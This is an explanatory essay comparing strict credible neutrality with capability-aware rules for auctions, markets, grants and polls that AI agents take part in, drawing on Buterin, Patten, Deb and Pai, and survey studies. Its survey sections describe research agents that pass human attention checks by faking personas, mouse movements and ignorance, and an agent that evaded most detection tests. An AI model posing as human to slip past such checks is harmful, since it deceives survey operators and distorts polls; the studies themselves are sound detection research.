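# Capability-aware rules versus strict neutrality for mechanisms facing AI agents

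## What credible neutrality means and what AI agents change

Credible neutrality is a principle for designing the rules of markets, elections, grant schemes and online platforms. Rules satisfy it if anyone who looks at them can easily see that they do not discriminate for or against specific people. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, set out the principle in *credible neutrality* (2020). It is still in use at Ethereum, where the Ethereum Foundation's *Mandate* (2026) describes the non-profit's role as that of a "credibly neutral steward".

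AI systems now act in some of the settings that these rules govern, and several researchers have proposed treating them differently from people, or treating strong systems differently from weak ones. These proposals are in tension with the principle that designers should favour nobody. Strict neutrality is the position that the same rule should apply to every participant, regardless of who or what they are or how capable they are. A capability-aware rule treats participants differently based on their capability, or on what the rule-maker presumes it to be.

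### Buterin's principle

Buterin summarizes a mechanism as an algorithm plus incentives. It takes inputs from many people, uses them to infer something about what those people value, and produces a decision they care about. In an auction, the inputs are bids, and the output is who gets the item and what the buyer pays. In an election, the inputs are votes, and the output is who holds each seat. A blockchain takes in blocks of transactions from participants, settles which chain of blocks the network accepts, and pays participants for correct behaviour. In Buterin's account, a mechanism works well when its decision is the best available given what participants want (efficiency) and participants have reason to take part honestly (incentive compatibility).

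He explains neutrality mostly through pairs of examples. The rule "Anyone who mines a block gets 2 ETH" is credibly neutral (mining is the computing work that produces a block, and ETH is Ethereum's currency). The rule "Bob gets 1000 coins", justified because Bob has written a lot of code, is not. Though Bob may well deserve the money, the rule names him, and outsiders have to take somebody's word for his merits, whereas anyone can check whether a block is valid. Similarly, hiding any post that five people flag is neutral, but hiding any post that a moderation team judges to be prejudiced against blue-eyed people is not.

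The word "credible" adds a requirement about what participants believe about one another. These mechanisms serve large and diverse groups, and each member wants to be sure that the others will stay. Each must therefore find the rules fair and also see that everyone else does, which game theorists call common knowledge. Buterin says the neutrality should be clear even to a relatively uneducated observer, and even while hostile propagandists are trying to make the mechanism look rigged.

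Four design rules follow. A designer should not write specific people or outcomes into the mechanism, because most of the information in the result should come from the participants. In a market, for example, Charlie goes bankrupt because customers stop buying his widgets, not because the market's rules favor David's. The rules should also be public, and outsiders should be able to verify that the operator is following them. Votes and bids can remain private, because zero-knowledge proofs (cryptographic proofs that a statement is true which reveal nothing else) let anyone check that the rules were applied correctly without seeing the inputs.

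Buterin's next rule is to keep the mechanism simple, because complexity makes favoritism easier to hide. With fifty parameters that interact in complicated ways, a designer can probably find settings that produce whatever result he likes, whereas with one or two he can still favor a very broad group, such as the rich, but not a few friends. The last rule is to change the mechanism rarely. Somebody who fixed the rules years ago could not have known who would be well placed to profit from them today, but each revision lets the designer use current knowledge of who would benefit.

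Buterin treats neutrality as a matter of degree. Under his definition, a credibly neutral mechanism treats everyone fairly as far as that is possible "in a world where everyone's capabilities and needs are so different". He counts both block rewards and capitalism as fairly neutral, even though block rewards favour people with cheap electricity and good connections to hardware suppliers, and capitalism favours the wealthy.

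A mechanism does not breach credible neutrality just because an AI system outbids, outwrites or outvotes a person under equal rules, since the principle already tolerates differences in capability. A critic has to explain why the gap between AI systems and people differs in size or kind from the gaps already tolerated, or argue that the mechanism no longer serves its purpose.

That last argument draws on Buterin's own warning against "neutrality maximalism", the attitude that if something cannot be done completely neutrally, it should not be done at all. In his example, a blockchain treats all miners alike by paying them in coins, and all developers alike by giving them only thanks. Development then ends up badly underpaid relative to mining, and Buterin thinks it unlikely that the last 20 per cent of miners contribute more than the developers do. He argues that this sacrifices broad-sense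 neutrality for narrow-sense neutrality. A community that insists on narrow-sense neutrality will solve only the problems for which neutral mechanisms are easy to build.

Buterin therefore adds a second principle, efficacy, which says that a good mechanism must also solve the problem it exists for. A mechanism can be credibly neutral and still be terrible, as critics often say of patents. Where no neutral solution exists yet, Buterin accepts an imperfect one for the time being, such as a centralised check that an account belongs to a unique human.

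### What AI agents change

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in a mechanism, on its own behalf or someone else's. Researchers draw the boundary in different places. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as systems that pursue complex goals with significant autonomy, which means perceiving an environment, planning, and carrying out multi-step tasks. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) explicitly declines to choose among definitions. That is reasonable for a survey, but a platform that bans agents has to decide whether, for example, a twenty-line trading script counts as one.

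An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A participant's standing is the rights, quotas and duties they have in a mechanism, such as a registered voter's right to cast one ballot. Sharp and colleagues treat agents as delegates rather than tools, and the Ethereum Foundation holds that users should have the final say over their identities, assets, actions and agents. On that view, a rule against agents also restricts their principals.

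AI agents differ from human participants in several ways that matter for neutral rules, most obviously in number. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, counted about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to The Indian Express article *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. Those agents work openly for one company, but a problem arises when one party's many agents pass for many parties. This is a Sybil attack, a term that John Douceur introduced in *The Sybil Attack*, a paper on peer-to-peer computer networks, for "the forging of multiple identities". Such a network has access only to the identities that entities present, so a single entity that presents enough of them can control a large share of the network.

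Sybil attacks are older than AI agents, but agents can make the fake participants far more useful, since each one can write its own application or argue its own case. Buterin's example of a rule that hides a post when five people flag it is neutral as long as the five flags come from five people. If one party can run five plausible accounts, it can hide any post by itself, even though the text of the rule still treats everyone the same. His mining rule does not have this weakness, because it pays the same for blocks whether one account or fifty produced them. In general, rules that count participants are vulnerable to fake accounts in a way that rules that count work or money are not.

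Agents' speed and tirelessness cause a different kind of problem. According to the same Indian Express report, Anthropic screens every action its agents take, and it made more than a billion such decisions in August. Spread over 30,000 agents and 31 days, that is roughly one action per agent every 80 seconds. Many mechanisms depend on people being less active than this. A long form or a small prize limits participation without an explicit rule, because people would rather spend their time on other things. Agents remove that limit, but the result is not always bad. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Vitalik on AI and crypto* (2024), Buterin imagines thousands of AIs swarming over a $50 prediction market that no human would bother with.

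AI agents also have more strategic skill than older bots, which mostly repeated a narrow routine. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete, found that Claude Mythos Preview could do work that would take a human "at least" 16 hours. An agent that can complete a project of that size can also study a mechanism's rules. Few real mechanisms are perfectly incentive-compatible, so there is usually some strategy that gives a better outcome than honest play. Most people never look for it, but an agent can look in every round, and its principal can copy whatever it finds to all their other agents.

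AI agents differ from each other as well as from people. Sharp and colleagues group these differences under availability (who can get an agent at all), quality and quantity. Quality includes the underlying model's intelligence and the agent's speed, reliability, access to tools and temperament. Temperament matters because an aggressive agent may do well in a negotiation and badly in customer service. A small trial suggests that differences in quality cost users money. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude models trade their belongings for them, and those with the weaker model got worse prices without noticing.

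The quality and quantity of agents can also substitute for each other. Sharp and colleagues report that several middling agents may outperform a single better one, particularly when they use different models and tools, but that the returns from adding agents fall sharply when they are all alike. This is awkward for a rule-maker, because limiting the number of agents per principal favours whoever can afford the best one, while restricting the best models favours whoever can afford many agents.

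One option is to leave the rules unchanged. Buterin came close to that view in 2024, at least for the near term. In a post covered by The Block's *Vitalik Buterin details four ways cryptocurrency and AI can overlap* (2024), he wrote that the most promising uses of AI are those where the mechanism stays roughly as it was and "the individual players become AIs". He was writing about what would be easiest to get right, and he argued that AI players let existing mechanisms work at a much smaller scale. Whether human players would still do well alongside them is a separate question.

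### Three kinds of rule

Designers who want to narrow the gap can choose from three kinds of rule, and Buterin's 2020 essay contains an example of each.

A class-based rule sorts participants by kind, such as human or AI agent. The filter that admits only accounts belonging to a unique human is an example. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions a version with finer classes, in which agents would carry credentials so that a person's agent deals only with others of similar capability. A simple split between humans and agents would not have helped the people in Anthropic's trial who had the weaker model, because everyone there had an agent.

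A behaviour-based rule sorts participants by what they measurably do. For example, ride-sharing companies drop drivers whose ratings fall too low, and Buterin observes that people angry about political moderation on social media often don't object to this. The companies can apply the rule using only the ratings, without deciding what a driver is. But the record belongs to an account, so a party with many accounts can spread its conduct across them until no single one looks unusual.

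A uniform levelling rule applies equally to everyone, and designers choose it to reduce the benefit of a capability advantage. Quadratic voting is the standard example: casting *n* votes on an issue costs *n*² credits, so one vote costs 1 credit, ten votes cost 100, and a voter with a hundred times the budget gets only ten times the votes. Such a rule is compatible with strict neutrality, at least in principle, because it doesn't sort participants into classes, but it still requires a way to verify that no one votes under several identities.

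One question in the dispute over these rules is whether treating AI agents differently can be justified at all. Buterin's four rules do not forbid it outright, since "AI agents" is a very broad group and a rule against them need not name a specific person or result. His principle of efficacy may even be a reason for it when an open mechanism has stopped working. But under that principle, whoever wants the exception must show that the mechanism is failing and that the proposed rule would fix it.

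The other question is whether anyone can apply such a rule without a gatekeeper, meaning a party whose judgement or certificate decides who may take part and on what terms. Buterin argues that people trust rewards for miners more than rewards for developers because miners are easier to verify, while attempts to identify developers easily draw accusations of favouritism. Telling a person from an AI agent looks much more like identifying developers. There is no mined block to check, so somebody has to judge, and participants have to trust whoever does.

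For applications that need only protection against Sybil attacks, the Ethereum Foundation recommends something narrower than proof of identity, such as a security deposit. A deposit makes ten thousand accounts expensive, and no one has to check who or what controls them. But it burdens a rich principal less than a poor one, and it does not change the gap between strong and weak agents.

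## Equal rules and equal outcomes when participants differ in capability

A mechanism is procedurally neutral if it applies the same rule to every participant, and outcome-neutral if participants, or groups of them, end up with comparable results. A flat deposit is procedurally neutral but not outcome-neutral, because a rich participant pays it more easily than a poor one. Applying the same rule usually produces comparable results among people of roughly equal ability, but not when some participants are much more capable than others.

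### Anonymous rules and lopsided results

Economists have a formal version of procedural neutrality, which they call anonymity or symmetry. Each participant sends a message (a bid, a ballot, an application), and the mechanism turns the full list of messages into a result for each of them. The mechanism is anonymous if swapping two participants' names only swaps their results. Write x₁(a, b) for what participant 1 gets when she sends a and participant 2 sends b, and x₂(a, b) for what participant 2 gets. The condition is then

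x₁(a, b) = x₂(b, a) for all messages a and b.

With more participants, the same must hold for every pair, and the swap must leave everybody else's result unchanged.

Suppose an AI agent and a person compete for 1,000 advertising slots. The seller auctions them one at a time, and the highest bidder wins and pays the runner-up's bid. The agent is slightly better at choosing what to show, so each slot is worth $101 to it and $100 to the person. In this kind of auction, both do best by bidding what a slot is worth to them. The agent therefore wins all 1,000 slots at $100 each and gains $1,000, while the person gets nothing. The auction is anonymous, because the person would have won every slot if the two had swapped bids, but a 1 per cent advantage still gives the agent all of them. A lottery for each slot would also be anonymous, and it would give each of them about 500.

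A seller can deliberately discriminate even when the auction rules are anonymous. Deb and Pai (2017), in *Discrimination via Symmetric Auctions*, studied sealed-bid auctions in which the highest bid above a reserve price wins and the payment formula ignores who submitted which bid. They proved that confining a seller to such auctions "imposes virtually no restriction on her ability to discriminate". This is possible because a bidder's payment can depend on the rivals' bids, and different bidders face different rivals.

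In a simplified example, a seller knows from past auctions that the strong bidder usually bids above $50 and the weak bidder usually bids below. She adds a clause under which any bidder whose rival bids less than $50 pays a $10 surcharge, win or lose. The clause is the same for both bidders, but the strong bidder pays nearly every time and the weak one hardly ever. If she changes "less than" to "more than", the surcharge falls on the weak bidder instead. Deb and Pai use more elaborate payment formulas, which also change how much each bidder bids and therefore who wins.

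Their result assumes that the seller knows roughly how much each bidder tends to value the item, and that bidders can bear an occasional large payment. Some simple extra restrictions limit the seller. For example, a rule against charging or subsidising losers would block part of the surcharge scheme, and Deb and Pai show that the seller then cannot always maximise her revenue.

In a mechanism with AI agents, a designer can use rules that look identical for everyone to help weaker participants without asking who is an AI agent, but she can also use such rules to favour her friends. This risk of favouritism is a good argument for Buterin's demand that mechanisms be simple, because outsiders can spot a surcharge clause much more easily in a two-line rule than in a formula fitted to years of past bids.

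### Neutral reasons, neutral effects, neutral treatment

Political philosophers have long debated a similar distinction when asking whether the state should be neutral between its citizens' ideas of what makes a life worth living. Their arguments apply to AI agents only by analogy, because they concern what people want, whereas AI agents raise a problem about what participants can do. *Neutrality, Political* describes the choice as one between neutral reasons for legislation and the more exacting demand that legislation have equal impact. The choice depends on the deeper values that made neutrality attractive.

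John Rawls's theory of justice is the usual example of neutral reasons. Rawls imagines people choosing principles for their society behind a "veil of ignorance", where they don't know their own conception of a good life. *Neutrality* (2014), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, explains that the justification of his principles therefore doesn't presuppose that any such conception is true. Rawls claimed neutrality of aim for his theory, not neutrality of effect. Buterin borrows the phrase "veil of ignorance" to argue against frequent rule changes, but in his version the designer doesn't know who will be in a position to profit years later.

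In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz, a critic of liberal neutrality, defined neutrality by its effects, as helping or hindering the parties to a contest to an equal degree. He distinguished it from fairness and argued that acting neutrally is sometimes unfair. Someone could therefore accept that the advertising auction is neutral and still object that it is unfair.

In *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality* (1989), Will Kymlicka argued that communitarian and republican critics had misread liberal theory when they said that the liberal state is biased towards individualistic ways of life. Alan Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), draws partly on Kymlicka to argue that liberals could not require the state to affect all ways of life equally. Even basic liberties make boring and unpopular ways of life harder to sustain, because people are free to leave them, and a fair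 distribution of wealth disadvantages people with expensive tastes. Patten points out that liberals do not think anyone owes these people compensation.

Lowry (2011) reports in *Perfectionism for Neutralists* that most prominent defenders of neutrality have therefore settled on neutral justification. But Lowry also reports Michael Pendlebury's objection that the border between justification and effect is less clear than it seems. If a policy leaves some group worse off, members of that group may reasonably find the official justification less convincing for that reason. An operator who tells human participants that they lost under perfectly neutral rules will probably get this reaction.

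Patten proposes a third conception. He distinguishes the state's intentions, the policy itself and the policy's likely effects. Judging by intentions alone would count too many policies as neutral. Legislators might establish an official church without caring whether its doctrine is true, because they expect the link to make the state more respected. Their reason is neutral between religions, but almost everyone would say that the policy is not. Judging by effects would count too few policies as neutral, since hardly any policy has equal effects. Patten therefore looks at the policy itself, and calls a state neutral in its treatment if its policies are equally accommodating of rival conceptions of the good.

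In his example, a local authority opens a field to any team sport. Many residents want to play softball and few want to play cricket, so the softball players get games and the cricketers never find enough people for a match. The authority has still treated them equally, because both groups have the same right to book the field. By the same reasoning, a platform that bans AI agents only to save on server costs has a neutral reason but does not treat agents and people equally.

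As Patten acknowledges, the idea depends on measuring what the state puts in separately from what comes out. The two are easy to separate when a philanthropist divides money between two projects, since she can either give them equal sums or aim for equal success. Measuring the input is harder in a grant round with AI agents, because reviewers' time can be counted per application or per applicant. If reviewers spend ten minutes on every application, a principal whose agent submits fifty gets more than eight hours of their time, while a person who submits one gets ten minutes.

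US employment law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating somebody differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a practice that is the same for everyone but falls harder on a protected group, and an employer can be liable for it without intending to discriminate. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a power company that required a high-school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. The requirements kept out many more Black applicants than white ones, and the company could not show that they measured ability to do the work. An employer has a defence if it can show that a practice is sufficiently related to the job, so employers must justify unequal outcomes but don't always have to eliminate them. AI agents are not a protected group, and neither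 are people who lack one, so this too is only an analogy.

Credible neutrality is most like Patten's neutrality of treatment. Buterin wants people to recognise a neutral mechanism "just by looking at the mechanism's design", which is the P in the schema. It is less like neutrality of intention, because outsiders can't see a designer's intentions, or neutrality of effect, because Buterin openly accepts unequal effects. Even his complaint about paying miners while only thanking developers fits this reading. Patten says that a town which builds a skateboard park should do its best to provide comparable facilities, such as swimming pools, for people with other tastes. A blockchain that rewards only mining is like a town that builds only the skateboard park. In employment law terms, credible neutrality rules out disparate treatment but tolerates a good deal of disparate impact.

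Patten's defence of equal treatment is conditional on a just distribution of income and wealth, because it draws partly on a passage in which Rawls discusses what a government may do once that distribution exists. If some people have strong agents and others have none because money is unfairly distributed, a market that treats everyone alike will pass that unfairness on. Patten also regards neutrality as a strong reason that other reasons can outweigh, much as Buterin does when he rejects neutrality maximalism.

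### Does "AI agents" name specific people?

Buterin's first design rule is not to write specific people or outcomes into a mechanism. Whether a rule about AI agents breaks this principle depends on how specific the class of AI agents is.

Formally, a class-based rule can satisfy anonymity. Deb and Pai describe a seller with two bidders, *i* and *j*, who wants to favour *i*. She asks each bidder to state an identity along with a value, and favours whoever claims to be *i*. The mechanism is anonymous because anyone who sent that message would get the same favour. Replacing "I am *i*" with "I am human" gives a class-based rule that is anonymous in the same sense. In the original example, the seller can deter lying because she knows there is only one *i* and can punish the bidders if both claim to be him. A website's operator doesn't know how many visitors are human, so even a thousand claims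 to be human wouldn't show that anyone had lied.

One reason to think such a rule breaches the principle is that its author can define the class to protect incumbents. Suppose a trading venue bars "software built on a language model". The rule allows established firms' older trading programs but excludes a new firm whose agent runs on a language model. It names no company, but every trader knows who benefits. The venue also knew which firms used which software when it wrote the rule, so it cannot claim the ignorance that makes old rules easier to trust.

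Membership in a category is also hard to verify. Buterin considers a 20-year monopoly for any invention credibly neutral, but admits that borderline cases pose serious challenges in deciding what qualifies. Patent offices employ examiners to settle such cases. Deciding what counts as an "AI agent" is at least as hard, because a person may write an application with a model's help or approve each of an agent's bids with a click.

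On the other side, Buterin concedes that simple rules can favour only very broad groups. Humanity is about as broad as a group can be, so a rule that favours humans over AI systems is a poor way to favour particular people. A ban on agents can also apply equally to every principal. A rule that bids must be entered by hand binds a bank and a student alike, just as a marathon's ban on bicycles binds every runner.

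That concession limits how much harm a simple rule can do, but it does not make every broad preference acceptable. A rule that paid the rich double would be simple and broad, but few people would call it neutral. A broad rule is less likely to favour particular people, but its breadth does not settle whether the class deserves different treatment.

The term "AI agent" doesn't name specific people, but a definition full of thresholds and exemptions can single them out in practice. A one-line criterion that outsiders can check would be compatible with the design rule, while a list of exempt products would not. For mechanisms that are not fully neutral, Buterin suggests safeguards such as time limits and a realistic way for participants to leave. An expiry date makes sense for a rule about AI agents, since any definition of them will soon be outdated. However, each renewal lets the designer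 change the definition, this time knowing exactly who the competitors are.

### Which advantages to level

The best argument for strict neutrality is that it protects newcomers. If the only requirement is a valid bid, a newcomer with no track record, certificate or personal connections can take part on the same terms as everyone else. Once an operator has to classify participants, newcomers must first show that they belong in the right class, while established participants have the time and money to influence how the classes are defined. Strict neutrality resists this kind of capture because there are no classes to influence. However, Deb and Pai's result shows that identical rules can still hide favouritism, so neutrality protects newcomers only if the rules are also simple enough to understand.

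However, strict neutrality can damage the mechanism it is supposed to protect. In the advertising auction, the person has no reason to keep bidding after losing a thousand times. If she leaves, the agent has no runner-up, and the price of a slot falls from $100 to the seller's minimum.

Outcome neutrality would keep her there, but it would waste more value as the gap in capability grew. If each slot is worth $101 to the agent and $100 to her, handing the slots out by lottery wastes only about $500 out of a possible $101,000. If the agent could make each slot worth $200, the lottery would waste about $50,000 out of a possible $200,000. Many mechanisms also exist to reward the skill that outcome neutrality would penalise. A prediction market that paid good and bad forecasters equally would give nobody a reason to gather information, so its prices would become useless.

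It is also unclear whether outcomes should be equal between individuals or between groups. Suppose 900 agents and 100 people share 1,000 slots. Equality between individuals gives each of them one slot, so the agents together get 90 per cent. Equality between the two groups gives each person five slots and each agent about half of one. Anyone who can pass an agent off as a person would then get about nine times as many slots for it.

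A middle position is to level only those advantages that do not serve the mechanism's purpose. This resembles the reasoning in *Griggs*, where the Court struck down the diploma requirement because the company could not connect it to the job. An advantage serves the purpose if the mechanism would make better decisions when every participant had it equally than when nobody had it. Otherwise, the advantage only moves winnings from one participant to another, and a rule can remove it without making the mechanism worse.

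A mechanism usually works better when all its participants know more. For example, if every trader in an election market knew more about the candidates, the market's forecast would improve. Knowledge of loopholes in the rules is an exception, because a mechanism works worse when everyone exploits them. Deb and Pai mention school-choice systems, where people have objected to gaming because social groups differ in their ability to do it. Strategy-proof designs remove that advantage.

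Whether greater speed benefits the public depends on the activity. If everyone who looks for security flaws found them a day sooner, users would be exposed for a day less. But if every stock trader reacted to the same news a millisecond sooner, the profit would still go to whoever reacted first, and prices would adjust sooner by the same amount, which makes little difference to somebody saving for retirement.

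Head-count fails wherever a mechanism counts people, as the five-flag rule does. It passes where a mechanism pays for work such as translating documents, because more workers produce more translations. Patten argues that the state has no reason to be neutral towards conceptions of the good that reject other people's self-determination. Similarly, a mechanism can refuse the forged identities used in a Sybil attack without giving up its neutrality, because the forger is taking away the equal say that the rule was meant to provide.

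Persuasion is the hardest capability to classify. A grant committee, for example, wants to fund the best projects. If an agent's prose would help a bad project as much as a good one, the reviewers learn nothing from it, and they lose little from a rule that limits its influence, such as a fixed form with short answers. But the same agent, even in the same application, may also help an inarticulate researcher explain a good idea, which helps the committee choose better.

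A problem with the purpose test is that somebody has to choose the purpose. A stock exchange exists to produce accurate prices, to let investors trade cheaply and to earn fees for its owners, and a fast trader may look useful for one of these purposes and harmful for another. An operator who chooses the purpose after seeing who wins can justify nearly any handicap. Pendlebury's point applies here too, because the participants who lose by the rule have good reason to doubt such a justification. The operator should therefore publish the purpose before anyone knows who will benefit.

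The same participant can also have several advantages at once, so an exchange that bars agents because they are fast also loses whatever they know. The test therefore favours rules that target a particular advantage over rules that exclude agents as a class. For example, an exchange could collect orders and match them once a second, which would make a one-millisecond lead nearly worthless but still let the better forecaster profit.

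## Which mechanisms AI participants harm and which they improve

Whether capable AI agents help or damage a mechanism depends mostly on what participants supply to it. Mechanisms that pay for correct information, or for work that is easy to check, tend to work better when a stronger participant joins. Others count participants, treat effort as a sign of quality, or favour whoever argues best. These worked tolerably among people because nobody could easily produce extra people, effort or arguments, but AI agents can now supply a convincing version of each. Bargaining and repeated pricing don't fit neatly into either group.

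### Forecasts, prices and checkable work

A prediction market trades contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract costs 40 cents and a trader has good reason to think the event 55 per cent likely, each contract she buys earns her 15 cents on average, and her buying pushes the price up towards 55 cents. Nobody has to know who she is or how she reached her estimate, and she loses money if her estimates are bad.

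Forecasting contests can get a similar effect from a scoring rule. Suppose a forecaster who states a probability *p* receives a penalty of (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it doesn't. If she really believes the probability is *q*, her expected penalty is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*),

which is smallest when *p* = *q*. Honest forecasting is therefore the best strategy for people and agents alike, and the organiser benefits from a better forecaster of either kind.

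AI forecasters caught up with the best humans during 2026. In February Metaculus (2026), which runs a forecasting platform, reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead and projected that AI systems would pass them by mid-2027. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The article also reports a July analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggesting that AI systems had reached parity with superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records.

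Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that parity here means the institute could not detect a difference. Its author, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, likens the tournament wins to exhibition results rather than strict head-to-head tests. He thinks agents do well because they can research nearly every part of a question, while people have to rely on judgement. For one question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

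Agents are weaker on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. The Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI systems did significantly worse on these questions, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts still rate the systems below top superforecasters. Policymakers would often find conditional forecasts the most useful.

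Trading profits are more dramatic but less reliable evidence. Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a US prediction market. That is nearly sixteen doublings, so the developer probably staked a large share of the balance repeatedly, and people mostly hear about the accounts that do this and avoid going broke. FutureSearch, the company that came fifth in the Cup, made a more ordinary 6 per cent on $100,000 between June and September.

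Agents can improve a market's prices while making its other participants poorer. Apart from fees, every dollar that one trader wins on a prediction market comes from another trader. In *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* (Hürriyet Daily News), Preseen co-founder Veniamin Veselovsky predicts that AI systems will soon dominate these sites, leaving little profit for ordinary investors who can't afford expensive tools. He has a commercial interest in this prediction because he sells such a system, but the reasoning is plausible. If the losing traders leave, the informed ones have nobody to profit from, and somebody may have to subsidise the market so that it keeps producing forecasts.

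Subsidies could be small if forecasts are cheap, and Buterin argues on this basis that AI agents make very small markets viable. A $50 market can't pay for a team of superforecasters, who by Astral Codex Ten's estimate cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, FutureSearch's AI system took only five minutes to estimate a 7 per cent chance that Americans will catch half as many respiratory infections by 2040.

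This supports only the cost side of Buterin's argument. A market also needs forecasts that are partly independent, and a thousand agents built on the same model may all make the same mistake. Hadfield and Koh (2025) similarly argue in *An Economy of AI Agents* that mistakes by AI shopping agents leave prices undistorted only if each buyer is a small part of the market and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero.

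Price arbitrage also pays participants for improving a market. If one exchange sells a contract for 40 cents and another will buy the same contract for 44, anyone can buy on the first, sell on the second and keep 4 cents. Repeated trades bring the two prices together, so later traders get about the same price on both exchanges. An agent can watch thousands of such pairs at once. Hadfield and Koh expect something similar in ordinary shopping, where agents that search with little effort could push sellers to compete harder. But extra speed in arbitrage adds little public value, as when stock traders race to react to the same news.

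Paid work fits the same pattern if checking it takes much less effort than doing it. A computer can verify a formal mathematical proof in moments, so it doesn't matter who wrote it or how many arrive. But if a person has to read every submission, agents can produce work faster than anyone can check it, which is the problem with large volumes of AI-written code and bug reports.

### Mechanisms that count heads

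Opinion polls count people, so they fail if one actor can pose as many. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested how hard that is in online surveys, using an agent built around OpenAI's o4-mini model. The model chooses the answers, while other software reads the survey page and fills it in with realistic mouse movements and occasional typos. Each run starts with a random persona, including age, education, income and party affiliation, and the agent keeps a record of its answers so that later ones are consistent with earlier ones.

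Westwood ran the agent 300 times on each of 20 attention checks, which survey firms use to catch careless people and simple bots. It made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8 per cent. He also set tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as writing Fortran code, and the agent declined 97.7 per cent of the time. Its apparent knowledge also varied with the persona's education. Personas with a postgraduate degree got 95.5 per cent of US state capitals right, compared with 30 per cent for those who had not finished high school.

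He then calculated that adding between 10 and 52 such respondents, depending on the poll, would have changed the apparent leader in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. Each fake respondent who backs the trailing candidate narrows the gap by one person, and because the polls averaged 1,599 respondents, a one-percentage-point lead was only about 16 people. Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) puts the cost at five cents per response, so 52 would cost $2.60.

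Westwood acknowledges that a real attacker would also need accounts on the survey panel, and that the panel would have to select them. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) therefore objects that he showed an agent can complete a survey when given the link, but not that it can survive on a platform that tracks devices, account histories and behaviour across many surveys. The reply also points out that he withheld his code.

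The objectors have a stake in the question, since one works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper also rejected their reply. But they are right that showing an agent can pass does not show how many do.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried to measure how many online survey respondents are AI agents. They gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person and to a range of AI agents, and kept the five that people almost never failed but commercial agents often failed. They then ran a survey containing those five tests on seven online platforms. Of the people tested in person, 2.4 per cent failed at least one of the five, compared with 6 per cent of respondents on Prolific and 41 per cent in a pool drawn from the Mechanical Turk marketplace.

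People who look up answers or paste in text can also fail, so these failure rates are only a rough count of agents. Still, they suggest that Rothschild and colleagues are right about the better platforms and Westwood is right about the worst.

Zhang and colleagues also asked an expert who knew all the tests to build an agent that could beat them. Four of the five tests never caught the final version, and the designer did not try to evade the fifth. The agent cost $6.23 per survey, while participants earned $1, so the researchers conclude that nobody could make money this way. But the loss might not deter somebody who wants to change the result. At that rate, 52 responses would cost about $324, a low price for flipping a national poll if the attacker can get the accounts.

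Public comments on proposed regulations have the same weakness when officials or journalists treat the totals as a measure of opinion. In the best-known case, which did not need language models, New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments in a 2017 proceeding on US internet rules were fake. An agent like Westwood's could make such a campaign harder to notice by giving every fake citizen a different argument and different spelling mistakes. Officials who weigh the content of comments rather than their number are less exposed to inflated totals, but they still have to read every comment.

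### Effort as a sign of quality

Employers often read a careful application as a sign of a good worker, partly because care takes time. Economists call this signalling, following a 1973 model by Michael Spence. Suppose being seen as a good worker is worth $20 to an applicant, and a tailored letter costs a good worker $10 of effort and a poor worker $30. Only good workers will write one, so the letter identifies them even if its content is useless. If a language model cuts both costs to a few cents, everyone sends a tailored letter and employers learn nothing from it.

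In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) looked for this collapse on Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short jobs. Their data cover 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They used a language model to grade applications on nine criteria, with extra weight on how well each application fitted the job. Near-copies of a worker's other applications got no credit for tailoring.

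Before the release of ChatGPT, raising this score by one standard deviation helped an applicant as much as lowering the bid by about $26. In the sample from after March 2024, a one-standard-deviation increase was worth about $15, even though a standard deviation now covered more points. The value per point fell from roughly $9 to roughly $3.

Records of workers' clicks suggest that employers were right to discount the letters. In the earlier period, workers who spent longer on an application tailored it better, and that effort predicted whether they would complete the job successfully. Among applications written with the platform's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones instead tended to be those that took less time. The average number of applications per job also rose from 29 to 63, so employers had more letters to read as the letters became less informative.

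To estimate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert fitted a model to the market before ChatGPT and simulated it without written signals. In the simulation, employers hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19 per cent less often and those from the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. Actual hiring may have changed less, because employers still get some information from applications and can look for other signals. But the main alternative on the platform is a worker's visible characteristics, including reputation, which account for only about 3 per cent of the estimated variation in ability.

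The simulated loss to the market as a whole is only 1 per cent, and employers gain very slightly because wages fall. Good workers suffer most of the harm, because they tend to charge more and can no longer show why. A rule against AI participants would do little for them, since the applicants are still people.

### Persuasion

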